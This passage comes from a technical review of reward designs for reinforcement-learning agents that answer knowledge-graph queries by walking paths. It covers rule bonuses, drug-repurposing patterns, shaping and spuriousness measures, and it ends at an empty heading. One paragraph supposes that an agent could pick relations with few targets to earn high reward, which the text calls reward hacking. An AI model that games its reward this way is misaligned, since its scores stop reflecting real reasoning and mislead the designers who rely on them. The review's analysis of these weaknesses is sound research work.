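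Later work also suggests that dropout does not fully prevent lock-in. Jiang and colleagues found that the quality of the agent's paths fell early in training as accuracy rose, most clearly on UMLS and Kinship, the graphs with the highest drop rates. Ma and colleagues' supervised warm start raised the MRR of Lin and colleagues' agent from 75.8 to 78.9 on NELL-995 and from 39.1 to 40.4 on FB15k-237, but did not improve it on WN18RR.

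### Hiding links according to a score

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *GMH*, argue that random dropout is inefficient on long walks, because the number of paths grows so quickly and the mask treats good and bad links alike. Their agent walks up to five hops and uses differentiated dropout, which is more likely to keep links with high scores:

$$P(\text{keep link to } e) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\psi(e_s, r_q, e)\big)$$

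Here ψ is the score from a pretrained ConvE model for the triple made of the query's source entity, the query relation and the entity at the end of the link. The sigmoid function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1.

They tested the mask on FC17, a graph based on Freebase with answers two to five hops away. The MRR was 22.38 without dropout, 22.15 with random dropout and 23.25 with differentiated dropout. The complete system, which also has a rule for stopping early, reached 23.75 with a standard deviation of 0.52 over three runs. If the other versions vary about as much, the difference between random dropout and none is noise, and the gain of 0.87 from differentiated dropout is modest. Random dropout may not have helped because of the length of the walks. A drop rate of 0.1 hides at least one link of a given two-hop path 19% of the time, and of a five-hop path 41% of the time.

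When ConvE's scores set the mask, the agent explores mainly the links that score highly, a bias that random dropout avoids. In the three-link example, suppose the mask keeps A with a probability of 90% and B and C with 30% each. With the same smoothing constant as before, B's chance of selection rises only from 5% to 5.6%, so the agent continues much as it would without dropout. If the mask instead keeps B with a probability of 90% and A and C with 30% each, B's chance rises to 57%. Zhang and colleagues also use the scores in the policy, so the mask and the policy are more likely to favour the same links.

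The score also measures whether an entity would be a good answer, not whether it would be a good intermediate step. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent has to name an opponent of the basketball player Stephen Curry. It goes from Curry to his team, then to the league, to another team, and finally to James Harden. Neither a team nor a league is a plausible answer to that question, so an accurate scorer could give low scores to the links the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues assume that high-scoring links are more likely to belong to good paths, but their experiments measure only whether the final answers are right.

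## 2019 to 2026: rewards that encode rules about good intermediate steps

An entity can be useful on the way to an answer without being a plausible answer itself, so rewarding intermediate steps requires some knowledge of what good steps look like. *Boosting question answering over knowledge graph*, by Zhao, Yuan and Wang, describes two mistakes an agent can make when only the final answer earns a reward. It may reach the answer through the wrong relations, as on a spurious path, or it may choose the right relations in the wrong order. For example, if the question is who treats Ann's mother, an agent that goes from Ann to her doctor and then to the doctor's mother has picked both relations correctly but earns 0, as it would for a random walk.

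### Learning the reward from example paths

*DeepPath* uses a hand-written reward that favors short and varied paths. Li and Cheng (2019) object in *DIVINE* that such rewards take expertise to design, that they have to be readjusted for every graph, and that small changes to them can shift accuracy a lot. *DIVINE* instead learns its reward from example paths, using the discriminator technique that *DREAM* also used in 2023.

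A program chooses the examples. For each relation, it takes the entity pairs that the relation links, searches for the shortest other path between them, and keeps only the sequence of relations. It then selects the five most frequent sequences that start with a relation the source entity has. The discriminator D learns to score these examples above the agent's own paths, and the agent's reward is:

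$$R = \delta\,\max\big(D(\text{agent's paths}) - D(\text{noise}),\,0\big)$$

The noise is a set of random numbers used in place of path vectors, and δ is 1 if the agent's paths reached the target and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore has to reach the target, and it earns more if its paths resemble the examples.

This method replaces the hand-written formula, but it still relies on the assumption that short, frequent paths reflect good reasoning. For DeepPath's film question, the single hop along filmReleaseRegion is short and probably frequent, so it could easily become an example to imitate.

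The discriminator also receives little information about each path. DIVINE represents a path as the sum of its relations' TransE vectors, which loses their order, so "mother, then doctor" has the same vector as "doctor, then mother". These sums may also barely differ between two routes to the same target, as with DeepPath's diversity reward.

Li and Cheng added DIVINE to both of the 2017 agents, DeepPath and MINERVA. DeepPath's mean average precision rose from 0.796 to 0.821 on NELL-995 and from 0.572 to 0.658 on FB15K-237. MINERVA gained much less. Its MRR rose from 0.725 to 0.731 on NELL-995 and from 0.293 to 0.296 on FB15K-237. Li and Cheng conclude from DeepPath's uneven gains that a fixed reward does not suit every graph, but they did not test this by varying DeepPath's reward. On FB15K-237, imitating the most frequent short paths without matching them to the source entity raised DeepPath's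 score to 0.640, about four fifths of the total gain.

### Rules mined from the graph

A program can also extract explicit rules from a graph. AnyBURL samples paths and looks for sequences of relations that often imply another relation. It might find, for example, that people born in a place are also born in the country where the place is located. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that the graph lists as facts. In RuleGuider, Lei and colleagues use this confidence as part of the reward:

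$$R = \lambda R_r + (1-\lambda) R_h$$

R_r is the confidence of the rule that the agent's path follows, and R_h is Lin and colleagues' shaped reward for the final entity. The agent trains first on R_r alone and then on the combined reward. One network chooses relations and another chooses entities.

Missing facts distort the confidence too. If a rule makes 100 predictions, of which 60 are listed and another 30 are true but unlisted, its confidence is 0.6 although 90% of its predictions are true.

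Lei and colleagues set λ by hand, to 0.65 on WN18RR, where the mined rules are good, and to 0.1 on NELL-995 and FB15k-237. The formula adds R_r whether or not the final answer is correct. With λ = 0.65, a correct answer reached without a rule earns 0.35, while a wrong answer reached by a rule with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.52, even if the embedding model scores that answer 0. With λ = 0.1, the same two walks earn 0.90 and 0.08.

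The agent followed rules less often once it was rewarded for the final answer. On WN18RR, the share of its top predictions that followed a rule fell from 69.2% at the end of the rule-only stage to 40.7% at the end of training. On NELL-995, it fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. Both drops are more than two fifths, although Lei and colleagues describe the agent as abandoning "a few rules" to find more answers.

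When both used ComplEx scores, RuleGuider had a higher MRR than Lin and colleagues' agent: 48.0 against 46.1 on WN18RR, 73.6 against 71.2 on NELL-995, and 39.5 against 39.3 on FB15k-237. On the WN18RR development queries, skipping the rule-only stage lowered RuleGuider's MRR from 46.5 to 45.7, and using a single network lowered it to 46.4. None of these tests removed R_r from the final stage, so they do not show how much the combined reward contributes.

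### Patterns from drug research

Drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, is a natural place for expert knowledge. The query is (drug, treats, ?), and the final reward is especially sparse. Hetionet, a biomedical graph used for this task, has 47,031 entities and about 2.25 million facts, but it offered Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, only 483 known treatments for training. Their system, PoLo, is MINERVA with an extra reward for walks that match one of ten patterns:

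$$R = \mathbb 1[\text{correct}] + b\,\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{10} s(M_i)\,\mathbb 1[\text{path matches } M_i]$$

Each pattern M is a sequence of entity types and relations, and s(M) is its confidence. The designers tried values of λ from 1 to 5 and two settings for b. If b is always 1, any matching walk earns the bonus. In the other setting, b is 1 only if the answer is correct. Five of the ten patterns are:

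| Pattern | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Drug → its class → another drug in the class → a disease that drug treats | 0.446 |
| Drug → gene it binds → disease associated with the gene | 0.184 |
| Drug → gene it binds → another drug that binds it → a disease that drug treats | 0.143 |
| Drug → side effect → another drug with that side effect → a disease that drug treats | 0.058 |
| Drug → disease it treats → a similar disease | 0.040 |

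The patterns come from an earlier study of Hetionet that evaluated 1,206 candidates. Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2020) report in *Integrating Logical Rules Into Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning for Drug Repurposing* that the study selected the effective ones through hypothesis testing and domain expertise, so the "expert" knowledge is partly statistical. For PoLo, they kept only the patterns with at most three hops and a positive weight in the study's statistical model of treatments. They estimated each pattern's confidence by sampling 5,000 matching paths and counting how often the graph lists the drug as a treatment for the disease at the end. The earlier study probably used some of the treatments on which PoLo was tested, which may have given PoLo a small advantage.

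PoLo reached an MRR of 0.402 on Hetionet, compared with 0.370 for MINERVA, which is the same agent with λ = 0. When Liu and colleagues also discarded all test paths that matched no pattern, the MRR rose to 0.430. This filter involves no reward, yet it raised the MRR almost as much as the bonus did. The bonus changed the agent's behaviour only modestly. PoLo followed a pattern in 41.7% of its test walks, compared with 36.9% for MINERVA, and 19.0% of those pattern-following walks were correct, compared with 17.6% for MINERVA.

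A designer who has good patterns could also apply them directly, without an agent. In the 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues found that combining the ten patterns with an agent worked better than using either alone. The agent with the pattern bonus reached an MRR of 0.396, compared with 0.354 for AnyBURL using the same patterns and 0.357 for MINERVA without them. On the standard graphs, they based the bonus on rules mined by AnyBURL, and applying rules of the same form directly worked better than using the agent. AnyBURL's MRR was 0.362 on FB15k-237 and 0.482 on WN18RR, compared with 0.302 and 0.461 for PoLo.

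PoLo used the pattern about shared side effects most, despite its low confidence. This pattern accounted for 37.3% of all test paths, or about nine tenths of those that followed any pattern. In one of these paths, PoLo suggests ergocalciferol, a form of vitamin D, for hypertension because ergocalciferol and captopril can both cause irreversible kidney failure, and captopril treats hypertension. The suggestion is not absurd, since researchers have run trials of ergocalciferol for hypertension, but a shared harm to the kidneys is a poor reason for it.

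### One drug query and three ways to fail

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with sorafenib, a cancer drug. Suppose the target of a training query is kidney cancer, b is always 1 or depends on the answer, and λ = 5, the highest value they tried. The first path below is theirs. The others are illustrations and may include links that are not in Hetionet.

| Path from sorafenib | Pattern confidence | Reward if b is always 1 | Reward if b requires a correct answer |
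|---|---|---|---|
| Binds AURKC → also bound by pazopanib → treats kidney cancer | 0.143 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Binds KDR → interacts with VEGFA → associated with kidney cancer | none | 1 | 1 |
| Binds CYP3A4 → also bound by pazopanib → treats kidney cancer | 0.143 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Kinase inhibitor → class includes tofacitinib → treats rheumatoid arthritis | 0.446 | 2.23 | 0 |

The CYP3A4 path is one case where the rule is wrong. CYP3A4 is a liver enzyme that breaks down a large share of all medicines, so two drugs that bind it need not share any use. The path still earns as much reward as the one through AURKC because the pattern accepts any gene. A better pattern would accept only genes through which a drug has its intended effect, but the graph would have to record which genes those are.

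The rules are also incomplete. The path through KDR and VEGFA is close to how sorafenib works. KDR encodes a receptor that the drug blocks, and VEGFA encodes a growth factor that acts on this receptor and helps kidney tumours grow blood vessels. None of the ten patterns contains a link between two interacting genes, so this path earns less than the one through the liver enzyme. The designer could add a pattern for it, but other sound paths whose patterns are missing will also earn less until someone notices.

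The arthritis path shows a problem with the weights. The class pattern has the highest confidence of the ten and may be a good rule, but with λ = 5 and b always 1, following it to a wrong disease earns more than twice the reward for a correct answer without a pattern. The wrong answer earns less than the correct one only if λ is below 1/0.446, or about 2.2. Giving the pattern reward only for correct answers also fixes the problem, but then a walk to a true but unlisted treatment earns nothing, as with MINERVA's reward.

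Even that requirement does not fully protect accuracy, because the agent chooses a route without access to the answer. Suppose a route without a pattern is correct 30% of the time, and a route that follows the class pattern is correct 10% of the time. With λ = 5, the first earns an average reward of 0.30 and the second earns 0.10 × 3.23, or about 0.32. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore prefer the second route, even though it is correct only a third as often.

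### Rewarding specific paths instead of listed patterns

A designer can avoid listing patterns by rewarding a general property of good explanations. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, start from a path that is correct but tells a scientist little: sunitinib is an anticancer agent, anticancer agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Their system, REx, favours specific entities over general ones. It scores an entity v by its information content:

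$$IC(v) = -\log\frac{\deg(v)}{|\mathcal G|}$$

Here deg(v) is the entity's number of links and |G| is the number of facts in the graph. On a graph the size of Hetionet, using natural logarithms, an entity with 10,000 links scores about 5.4 and one with 10 links scores about 12.3. The reward is the average information content of the path if it reaches the right disease, and 0 otherwise. The agent may therefore prefer a route that reaches the right disease less often if the entities along it are specific enough.

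The number of links measures specificity imperfectly, because popular research subjects have more recorded links than neglected ones. Nunes and colleagues therefore group similar entities into clusters and count each cluster's links separately for each relation. They also stop the walk as soon as it reaches the target disease. This rule suits explaining a given drug–disease pair, but it requires knowing the disease in advance.

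The table gives the MRRs on three biomedical graphs. Over five runs, the standard deviations ranged from 0.004 to 0.028.

| Graph | MINERVA | PoLo | REx | REx without information content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetionet | 0.370 | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| PrimeKG | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| OREGANO | 0.220 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.244 |

Information content made no difference on PrimeKG, where PoLo also did slightly worse than MINERVA. On Hetionet, its benefit depended on how the designers calculated it. Plain information content gave an MRR of 0.391, practically the same as leaving it out, and the clustered version gave 0.370. Only the version that counts links separately for each relation raised accuracy. Li and Cheng complained about this kind of sensitivity in 2019.

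Specific paths aren't necessarily relevant either. On Hetionet, REx most often produced paths through side effects, as PoLo had. A rare side effect has few links, so it gets a high score even if it is unrelated to how the drug works.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Other designs reward the agent for getting closer to the answer. The designer needs a measure of distance and, during training, the answer, but doesn't need to know any rules about the subject.

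Potential-based shaping is the safest way to reward good intermediate steps. Feng (2021) used it in an agent that answers questions in ordinary language, based on the Stepwise Reasoning Network (Qiu et al., 2020). In *Natural Language Question Answering via Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Feng reports that shaping raised Hits@1 on two benchmarks. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, since shaping can still affect how well an agent learns.

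Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Walk Wisely on Graph*, use two agents in a system called FULORA. They sort the entities into clusters with similar TransE vectors. One agent, GIANT, walks between clusters and guides the other, DWARF, which walks on the original graph. In addition to the usual reward for reaching the target cluster, GIANT receives a bonus on each move from a cluster c to a cluster c′:

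$$\alpha\big(\text{sim}(c',\text{target}) - \text{sim}(c,\text{target})\big)$$

The function sim is the cosine similarity of the clusters' vectors. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, and Wang and colleagues present a theorem that it leaves GIANT's best policy unchanged. They do not set the final potential to zero, an omission Grześ warned about. This should do little harm here, because no cluster is more similar to the target than the target itself, so the leftover potential is highest at the right answer if GIANT can reach it.

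DWARF's reward combines the terminal reward with its similarity to GIANT's current position:

$$(1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda\,\text{sim}(\text{GIANT},\text{DWARF})$$

FULORA learns λ during training, raising it when GIANT has reached the right cluster and DWARF is too far away, and lowering it otherwise. An earlier two-agent system, CURL, encouraged its second agent to follow the first even when the first was wrong, which Wang and colleagues say could penalise reasonable steps. FULORA requires guidance only when GIANT has reached the right cluster, although the designers still have to choose α and the distance that counts as too far. In their tests, too much guidance or too large a progress bonus lowered accuracy.

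With three-hop walks, FULORA had a higher MRR than CURL on all three datasets: 72.5 versus 70.8 on NELL-995, 49.1 versus 46.0 on WN18RR, and 36.4 versus 30.6 on FB15K-237. Its lead was clearest on longer walks. DWARF also uses an attention mechanism to choose among neighbours, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, combine several kinds of step reward in an agent that finds background knowledge for a language model. The language model then uses this knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions. The reward for each step has four terms:

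$$\mathcal R = r_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{rel}}\,\text{sim}(r_t,q) + \lambda_{\text{goal}}\big(\text{sim}(v_{t+1},g)-\text{sim}(v_t,g)\big) + r_{\text{reach}}$$

The reward has four terms: a fixed penalty for each step, a reward for a relation r_t that resembles the question q, a reward for moving from entity v_t towards the goal g, and a bonus of λ_reach for reaching g. The designer sets all the weights.

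The goal term is potential-based, so its total depends only on where the walk starts and ends. A walk that moves away from the goal and later returns collects the same total as one that approaches steadily, although Lou and colleagues write that the term ensures a steady approach. This equal treatment is useful because a good path may have to pass through an entity that does not resemble the answer. However, before the agent chooses, RACER also removes links with low similarity to the question and the goal, and these may include the link the agent needs.

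The relation term does not cancel in this way. Suppose every hop along a relevant relation earns 0.3 and the step penalty is 0.1. Each hop then adds 0.2, so a four-hop route to the goal earns 0.6 more than a one-hop route with the same goal bonus. If that bonus were below 0.6, an agent could earn more by taking four hops and never reaching the goal than by going straight to it. A step penalty at least as large as λ_rel would prevent this, because the similarity cannot exceed 1.

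During training, the goal is the correct answer. During testing, the correct option is not given, so RACER treats each option as the goal in turn and searches for a path to it. A good path to an option is therefore not enough to show that the option is right, and the language model still has to choose between the options.

With GPT-4 as the language model, RACER answered 84.7% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4 alone. Removing the filter on links lowered accuracy to 80.1%, and removing the shortest example paths that guide training lowered it to 81.5%. Lou and colleagues did not remove the reward terms one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

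### The case for rewarding good steps

The main practical argument for these rewards is that they let an agent learn from fewer successes. PoLo trained on fewer than 500 known treatments, which is very few for learning from scratch how drugs work. From about the 20th pass through the training data, its pattern-following paths became clearly more accurate than MINERVA's. In a validation test restricted to paths that matched a pattern, PoLo's Hits@1 rose while MINERVA's fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bonus reduces overfitting by steering the agent towards paths that also work for new drugs.

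There is also some evidence that people prefer the resulting paths. Lei and colleagues drew 300 facts from FB15k-237 and showed crowd workers two paths to the correct answer for each, one from RuleGuider and one from Lin and colleagues' agent. A majority of the three judges preferred RuleGuider's path in 63% of the cases that counted.

Two life-science graduates rated explanations for ten drug–disease pairs, and both preferred REx's to MINERVA's every time. This comparison is less informative about the reward itself, because REx explanations merge several paths and add terms from medical vocabularies.

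Experts can also check the rules before training. A pharmacologist could read PoLo's ten patterns in a few minutes, notice that one treats a shared liver enzyme as evidence of a shared use, and ask the designers to narrow it. Experts can't find and correct a mistaken assumption in ConvE's scores this way, because the scores come from thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning to a reader.

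## 2021 to 2023: checking whether rewarded paths make sense

Crowd workers preferred RuleGuider's paths to those of Lin and colleagues' agent, but they only had to pick the better of two paths, so both could have been poor. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) had people judge each path on its own. These people found more than 60% of the paths they judged from Lin and colleagues' agent unreasonable.

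One query was for the manner of death of the actor Chuck Connors. The model reached the correct answer, natural causes, through a path that included Los Angeles. This worked because many people in the graph were born or died in Los Angeles and most of them died of natural causes, but a link to the city is no reason to believe that Connors did.

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues introduced a measure of spurious paths that requires no human labels, and they used it to reward an agent.

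### The 2021 benchmark

Lv and colleagues built a new graph, WD15K, with 15,817 entities and 176,524 facts. They took most of the entities from FB15k-237 but used Wikidata's relations, which are easier to read. They held back 5% of the facts for testing. For each test fact, a program listed every path of up to three hops from the source to the target. This produced about 16 million paths, or roughly 1,800 per fact, far too many to label by hand.

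They reduced the number by dropping the entities and keeping only the relations. For example, one rule is that a person married to a film's producer acted in that film. Every path that uses these relations to answer a query about a film's cast follows this rule, whichever film it starts from. The 16 million paths follow only 96,019 different rules.

The annotators concentrated on the 15,458 of these rules that the rule miner AnyBURL gave a confidence of at least 1%, which cover about 90% of the paths. For each rule, they saw diagrams of up to ten real paths and labelled each path as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). A rule's score is the average over its labelled paths, and every other path that follows the rule receives the same score. All rules with a lower confidence received 0.005, and all those that AnyBURL had not found received 0.069. These were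 the average scores in samples of 500 rules from each group.

The rule about the producer's spouse scored 0, although it correctly places Rani Mukherjee in the cast of *Veer-Zaara*. A rule that infers a musician's instrument from their occupation did much better. Its labels also show how subjective the task is, because inferring that a guitarist plays guitar scored 1 for Sheryl Crow but only 0.5 for Carly Simon.

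Lv and colleagues calculate three measures from these scores:

- **Path recall** is the share of test facts for which the system finds at least one path to the correct target.
- **Local interpretability** is the average score of the system's highest-ranked path to the correct target, counting only the facts for which it found one.
- **Global interpretability** is the product of the two, so a fact without a path counts as 0.

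Local interpretability can be misleading by itself. The rule learner NeuralLP scored 80.4 out of 100 for local interpretability, but it found paths for only 10.2% of the facts, so its global score was 8.2.

The table shows the main results. The name after the comma is the embedding model used for the reward (TuckER is a newer one). The last row gives the result of always choosing the highest-scoring path in the graph.

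| System | Hits@1 | Path recall | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent, DistMult | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent, ConvE | 24.3 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent, TuckER | 20.9 | 91.3 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| RuleGuider, DistMult | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| RuleGuider, ConvE | 38.0 | 88.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
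| RuleGuider, TuckER | 13.8 | 74.3 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Best path in the graph | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The best agent, RuleGuider with DistMult, has a global score of 30.6, about 69 points short of perfect. Around 37 of these points are out of reach because the graph has no fully reasonable path for many facts. The agent lost the other 33 by missing better paths that were available.

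AnyBURL did better than every reinforcement-learning agent on all four measures, so the agents' weaker paths did not make them more accurate. However, the benchmark may favour AnyBURL slightly, because a good rule that AnyBURL missed scores only 0.069.

### Shaping raised recall far more than path quality

Lin and colleagues' agent found paths for about 90% of the test facts, compared with 71% for MINERVA. Its local interpretability was between 1.1 points lower and 2.5 points higher than MINERVA's, depending on the embedding model. Even with DistMult, the best case, recall was 26% higher than MINERVA's and local interpretability only 9% higher. The reward may not explain all of this difference, because their agent also trains with action dropout.

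Lv and colleagues tested their shortcuts by having annotators label 300 paths from each system directly. The benchmark's global scores differed from the direct ones by only 1.8 points on average, but MINERVA's differed by 5.5. This is enough to change the comparison:

| System | Path recall | Global, direct labels | Local, direct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 70.7 | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent, DistMult | 89.4 | 29.1 | 32.6 |
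| Lin and colleagues' agent, ConvE | 91.2 | 24.1 | 26.4 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent, TuckER | 91.3 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

(The last column is the global score divided by path recall.)

With ConvE or TuckER, the shaped agent reached many more correct answers than MINERVA but had a slightly lower global score, so the extra answers brought no overall gain in reasonable paths. With 300 labels per system, each local score has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The gap between MINERVA and the DistMult agent could therefore be chance, but the gaps between MINERVA and the ConvE and TuckER agents probably are not. The shaped agent's paths aren't necessarily worse on the same queries, because it also answers queries that MINERVA misses, and the graph may have no good path for those.

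The reward for following mined rules improved the paths. RuleGuider's local interpretability was 3 to 5 points higher than that of Lin and colleagues' agent with the same embedding model. It was also 1 to 9 points higher when measured with the direct labels. This second comparison matters because the direct labels do not depend on AnyBURL, which supplied the rules for RuleGuider's reward and also determined which rules the benchmark's annotators labelled. With the TuckER embedding model, however, RuleGuider's recall was 17 points lower.

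*SQUIRE* (2022) applied the same three labels to paths on FB15k-237. MINERVA scored 12.5 and Lin and colleagues' agent scored 15.6, with 2.1% of each agent's paths fully reasonable. The SQUIRE model, which learns to write out paths from examples instead of from rewards, scored 20.8, with 7.3% of its paths fully reasonable. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 96 paths per system. If that was the sample size, each agent had two fully reasonable paths, and Lin and colleagues' agent scored higher than MINERVA because it had six more partially reasonable paths.

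The scores are lower than on WD15K partly because more than 70% of the FB15k-237 queries had no reasonable path, according to the annotators. For such a query, an agent can earn the terminal reward only by following an unreasonable path.

### Measuring spuriousness without human labels

Human labels are expensive, and those of Lv and colleagues apply only to WD15K. Jiang and colleagues instead calculate a path's spuriousness from the graph itself. They start from the same source entity, take every walk that follows the same relations in the same order, and count how many of these walks end at a listed answer:

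$$PS = 1 - \frac{\text{number of these walks that end at a listed answer}}{\text{number of these walks}}$$

In their example, the query is where Tom was educated, and MIT is a correct answer. The graph also lists his high school as a correct answer. Three paths lead from Tom to MIT:

| Path from Tom to MIT | Other walks along the same relations end at | Listed answers | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
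| Mary taught Tom and works at MIT | Tom's high school, where another of his teachers works | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Jerry was born in the same country as Tom and visited MIT | Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
| Tom's friend John studied at MIT | Stanford, where another friend studied | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |

(The paper swaps the labels of the first two paths when it calculates these values, but its description of each path makes clear which value belongs to which.)

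The measure also identifies the path from Obama through McCain to Hawaii as spurious. The path's last step goes from the US to one of its states, so if the graph contains all 50, only one walk in 50 ends at Hawaii and the path's spuriousness is 0.98.

### Two rewards based on spuriousness

Missing facts would make some good paths look spurious, so the reward gives partial credit for unlisted answers. Let e₁, …, e_N be the final entities of the N walks along the same relations, and let R_s be Lin and colleagues' shaped reward. The reasonableness of a path is the average of R_s over these entities:

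$$R_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_s(e_i)$$

Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of combining this with the reward for the agent's own answer, e_T:

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(R_s(e_T),\,R_r\big) \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \alpha R_r + (1-\alpha)R_s(e_T)$$

The weight α shrinks during training, so the agent first learns to prefer reasonable paths and later concentrates on correct answers. R_min has no weights to set. If the embedding model gives each of the three wrong universities a score of 0.2, Tom's paths to MIT earn:

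| Path to MIT | Lin and colleagues' reward | R_min | R_sum with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through his teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through his country of birth | 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Through his friend | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Both rewards therefore favour the sound path over a spurious one to the same answer, which potential-based shaping cannot do. Unlike PoLo, they do not require the designer to list good patterns. R_min also avoids over-rewarding a good pattern that leads to a wrong answer, because it never exceeds the reward for the answer itself, whereas R_sum can. If the agent goes through the other friend and answers Stanford, it receives 0.2 with R_min and 0.4 with R_sum.

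### The trade between accuracy and path quality

Jiang and colleagues report path quality as 100 × (1 − average spuriousness), calculated from each system's paths to the correct answers. Each cell below gives Hits@1, then path quality. The NELL-995 graph here has 10,105 entities and is much smaller than the usual version.

| Graph | MINERVA | Lin and colleagues' agent | Agent with R_min | Agent with R_sum |
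|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 78.5 / 68.6 | 90.5 / 65.3 | 89.1 / 87.3 | 90.5 / 71.3 |
| Kinship | 59.6 / 49.7 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 76.2 / 74.4 | 79.1 / 53.7 |
| FB15k-237 | 26.0 / 57.5 | 32.7 / 50.6 | 30.9 / 64.1 | 32.5 / 58.4 |
| WN18RR | 43.1 / 71.9 | 41.2 / 73.9 | 42.1 / 81.9 | 43.4 / 81.4 |
| NELL-995 | 51.6 / 81.4 | 65.0 / 79.1 | 65.7 / 81.5 | 63.8 / 78.1 |

On UMLS, R_min raised path quality from 65.3 to 87.3 but lowered Hits@1 from 90.5 to 89.1. On Kinship and FB15k-237, it also raised path quality and lowered Hits@1 by about two points. R_sum kept Hits@1 roughly level on these three graphs but improved path quality much less. On WN18RR, both rewards improved both measures.

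Jiang and colleagues explain the trade-off by pointing out that good rules have exceptions. "If A is a metal, A is solid" is a sound inference, but it gives the wrong answer for mercury. An agent that avoids unreliable paths will miss answers it can reach only through those paths.

MINERVA had better path quality than Lin and colleagues' agent on every graph except WN18RR, although it was usually less accurate. This agrees with the direct labels from 2021, where shaping and dropout together produced more correct answers without making the paths to them more reasonable.

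Both new rewards prevented the early fall in path quality that Lin and colleagues' agent showed as its accuracy rose. With R_min, path quality started higher and then held steady or rose. With R_sum, it rose at first and then slowly declined as α shrank.

Path quality on WN18RR fell when Jiang and colleagues allowed more hops. It fell less for their own agent than for MINERVA or the agent from Lin and colleagues.

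### When the reward is also the test

The agent with R_min was trained to maximise R_r, which is calculated the same way as path quality except for the partial credit. The rise from 65.3 to 87.3 therefore shows that the agent learned what the reward encouraged. It would also show that the paths became better reasons if low spuriousness always meant good reasoning, but it doesn't.

For example, suppose 80% of the walks along the same relations as Connors's path through Los Angeles end at natural causes. The path's spuriousness is then only 0.2, and it earns at least 0.8 with R_min, although Lv and colleagues consider it unreasonable. The measure captures how reliably a path leads to a listed answer, whereas the annotators judged whether the path gives a reason for that answer.

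A path that reaches an answer by coincidence can even have a spuriousness of 0. If Tom has only one dentist and she studied at MIT, only one walk follows those relations, and it ends at a listed answer. An agent could therefore earn a high reward by choosing relations that have few targets, which would be reward hacking.

Jiang and colleagues describe four cases from UMLS, which give mixed evidence. In one, both agents go from "physical object" to a broad category of disciplines along a relation called issue_in, and then to the correct answer, biomedical disciplines. Lin and colleagues' agent follows the last link backwards, as if two things were related because both are issues in the same field. Its path has a reasonableness score of 0.01. The agent with R_min follows issue_in forwards both times, which makes more sense, and its path scores 0.99.

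In another case, the agent with R_min predicts that a diagnostic reagent interacts with a chemical because the reagent interacts with a poison and the poison interacts with the chemical. This path also scores 0.99, but the first two interactions do not imply the third. The score is probably high because UMLS lists interactions between most kinds of chemicals.

The paper's main check on the measure uses AMIE+, a program that mines rules and applies them directly. Jiang and colleagues reason that mined rules are credible, so AMIE+ should score highly on a good measure. It had the highest path quality on all five graphs, from 68.8 on FB15k-237 to 99.2 on WN18RR. But they kept only AMIE+ rules above a minimum confidence, between 0.24 and 0.5 depending on the graph. Since confidence also depends on how many of a rule's predictions the graph lists, they selected rules by nearly the same quantity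 that they then measured.

Human labels are a more independent comparison. In the 2021 benchmark, AMIE+ had a local interpretability of 42.1, higher than any of the reinforcement-learning agents but well below half of the maximum. On the directly labelled sample, it scored only 34.4, about the same as MINERVA's 35.8. People therefore supported mined rules much less than the AMIE+ check assumes.

Lv and colleagues also tried replacing the human labels with rule confidence. MINERVA's global score was 5.4 with AnyBURL's rules and 0.4 with AMIE+'s, compared with 25.3 from direct labels, probably mainly because any path without a mined rule scored 0. Jiang and colleagues' measure avoids this fault because it can score any path, but the result is a warning against treating graph statistics as a substitute for human judgement.

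In a fairer test of R_min, people would label paths from agents trained with and without it, not knowing which agent produced each path. Jiang and colleagues report no such test.

They do acknowledge three limitations:

- **Sparse graphs:** If an entity has few links, there are few other walks to compare with a path. This may be why all the agents had similar path quality on NELL-995.
- **False facts:** The measure assumes that every fact in the graph is true, so a wrong link can make a bad path look good.
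- **Search cost:** For every training walk, the program has to find all the other walks along the same relations, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of hops. Training took 20 hours on FB15k-237 and at most 10 on the other graphs.

Missing facts also distort the test results, which give no partial credit. If the graph did not list Tom's high school, the path through his teacher would have a spuriousness of 1/2, the same as the path through his friend.

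### Later audits with reference paths

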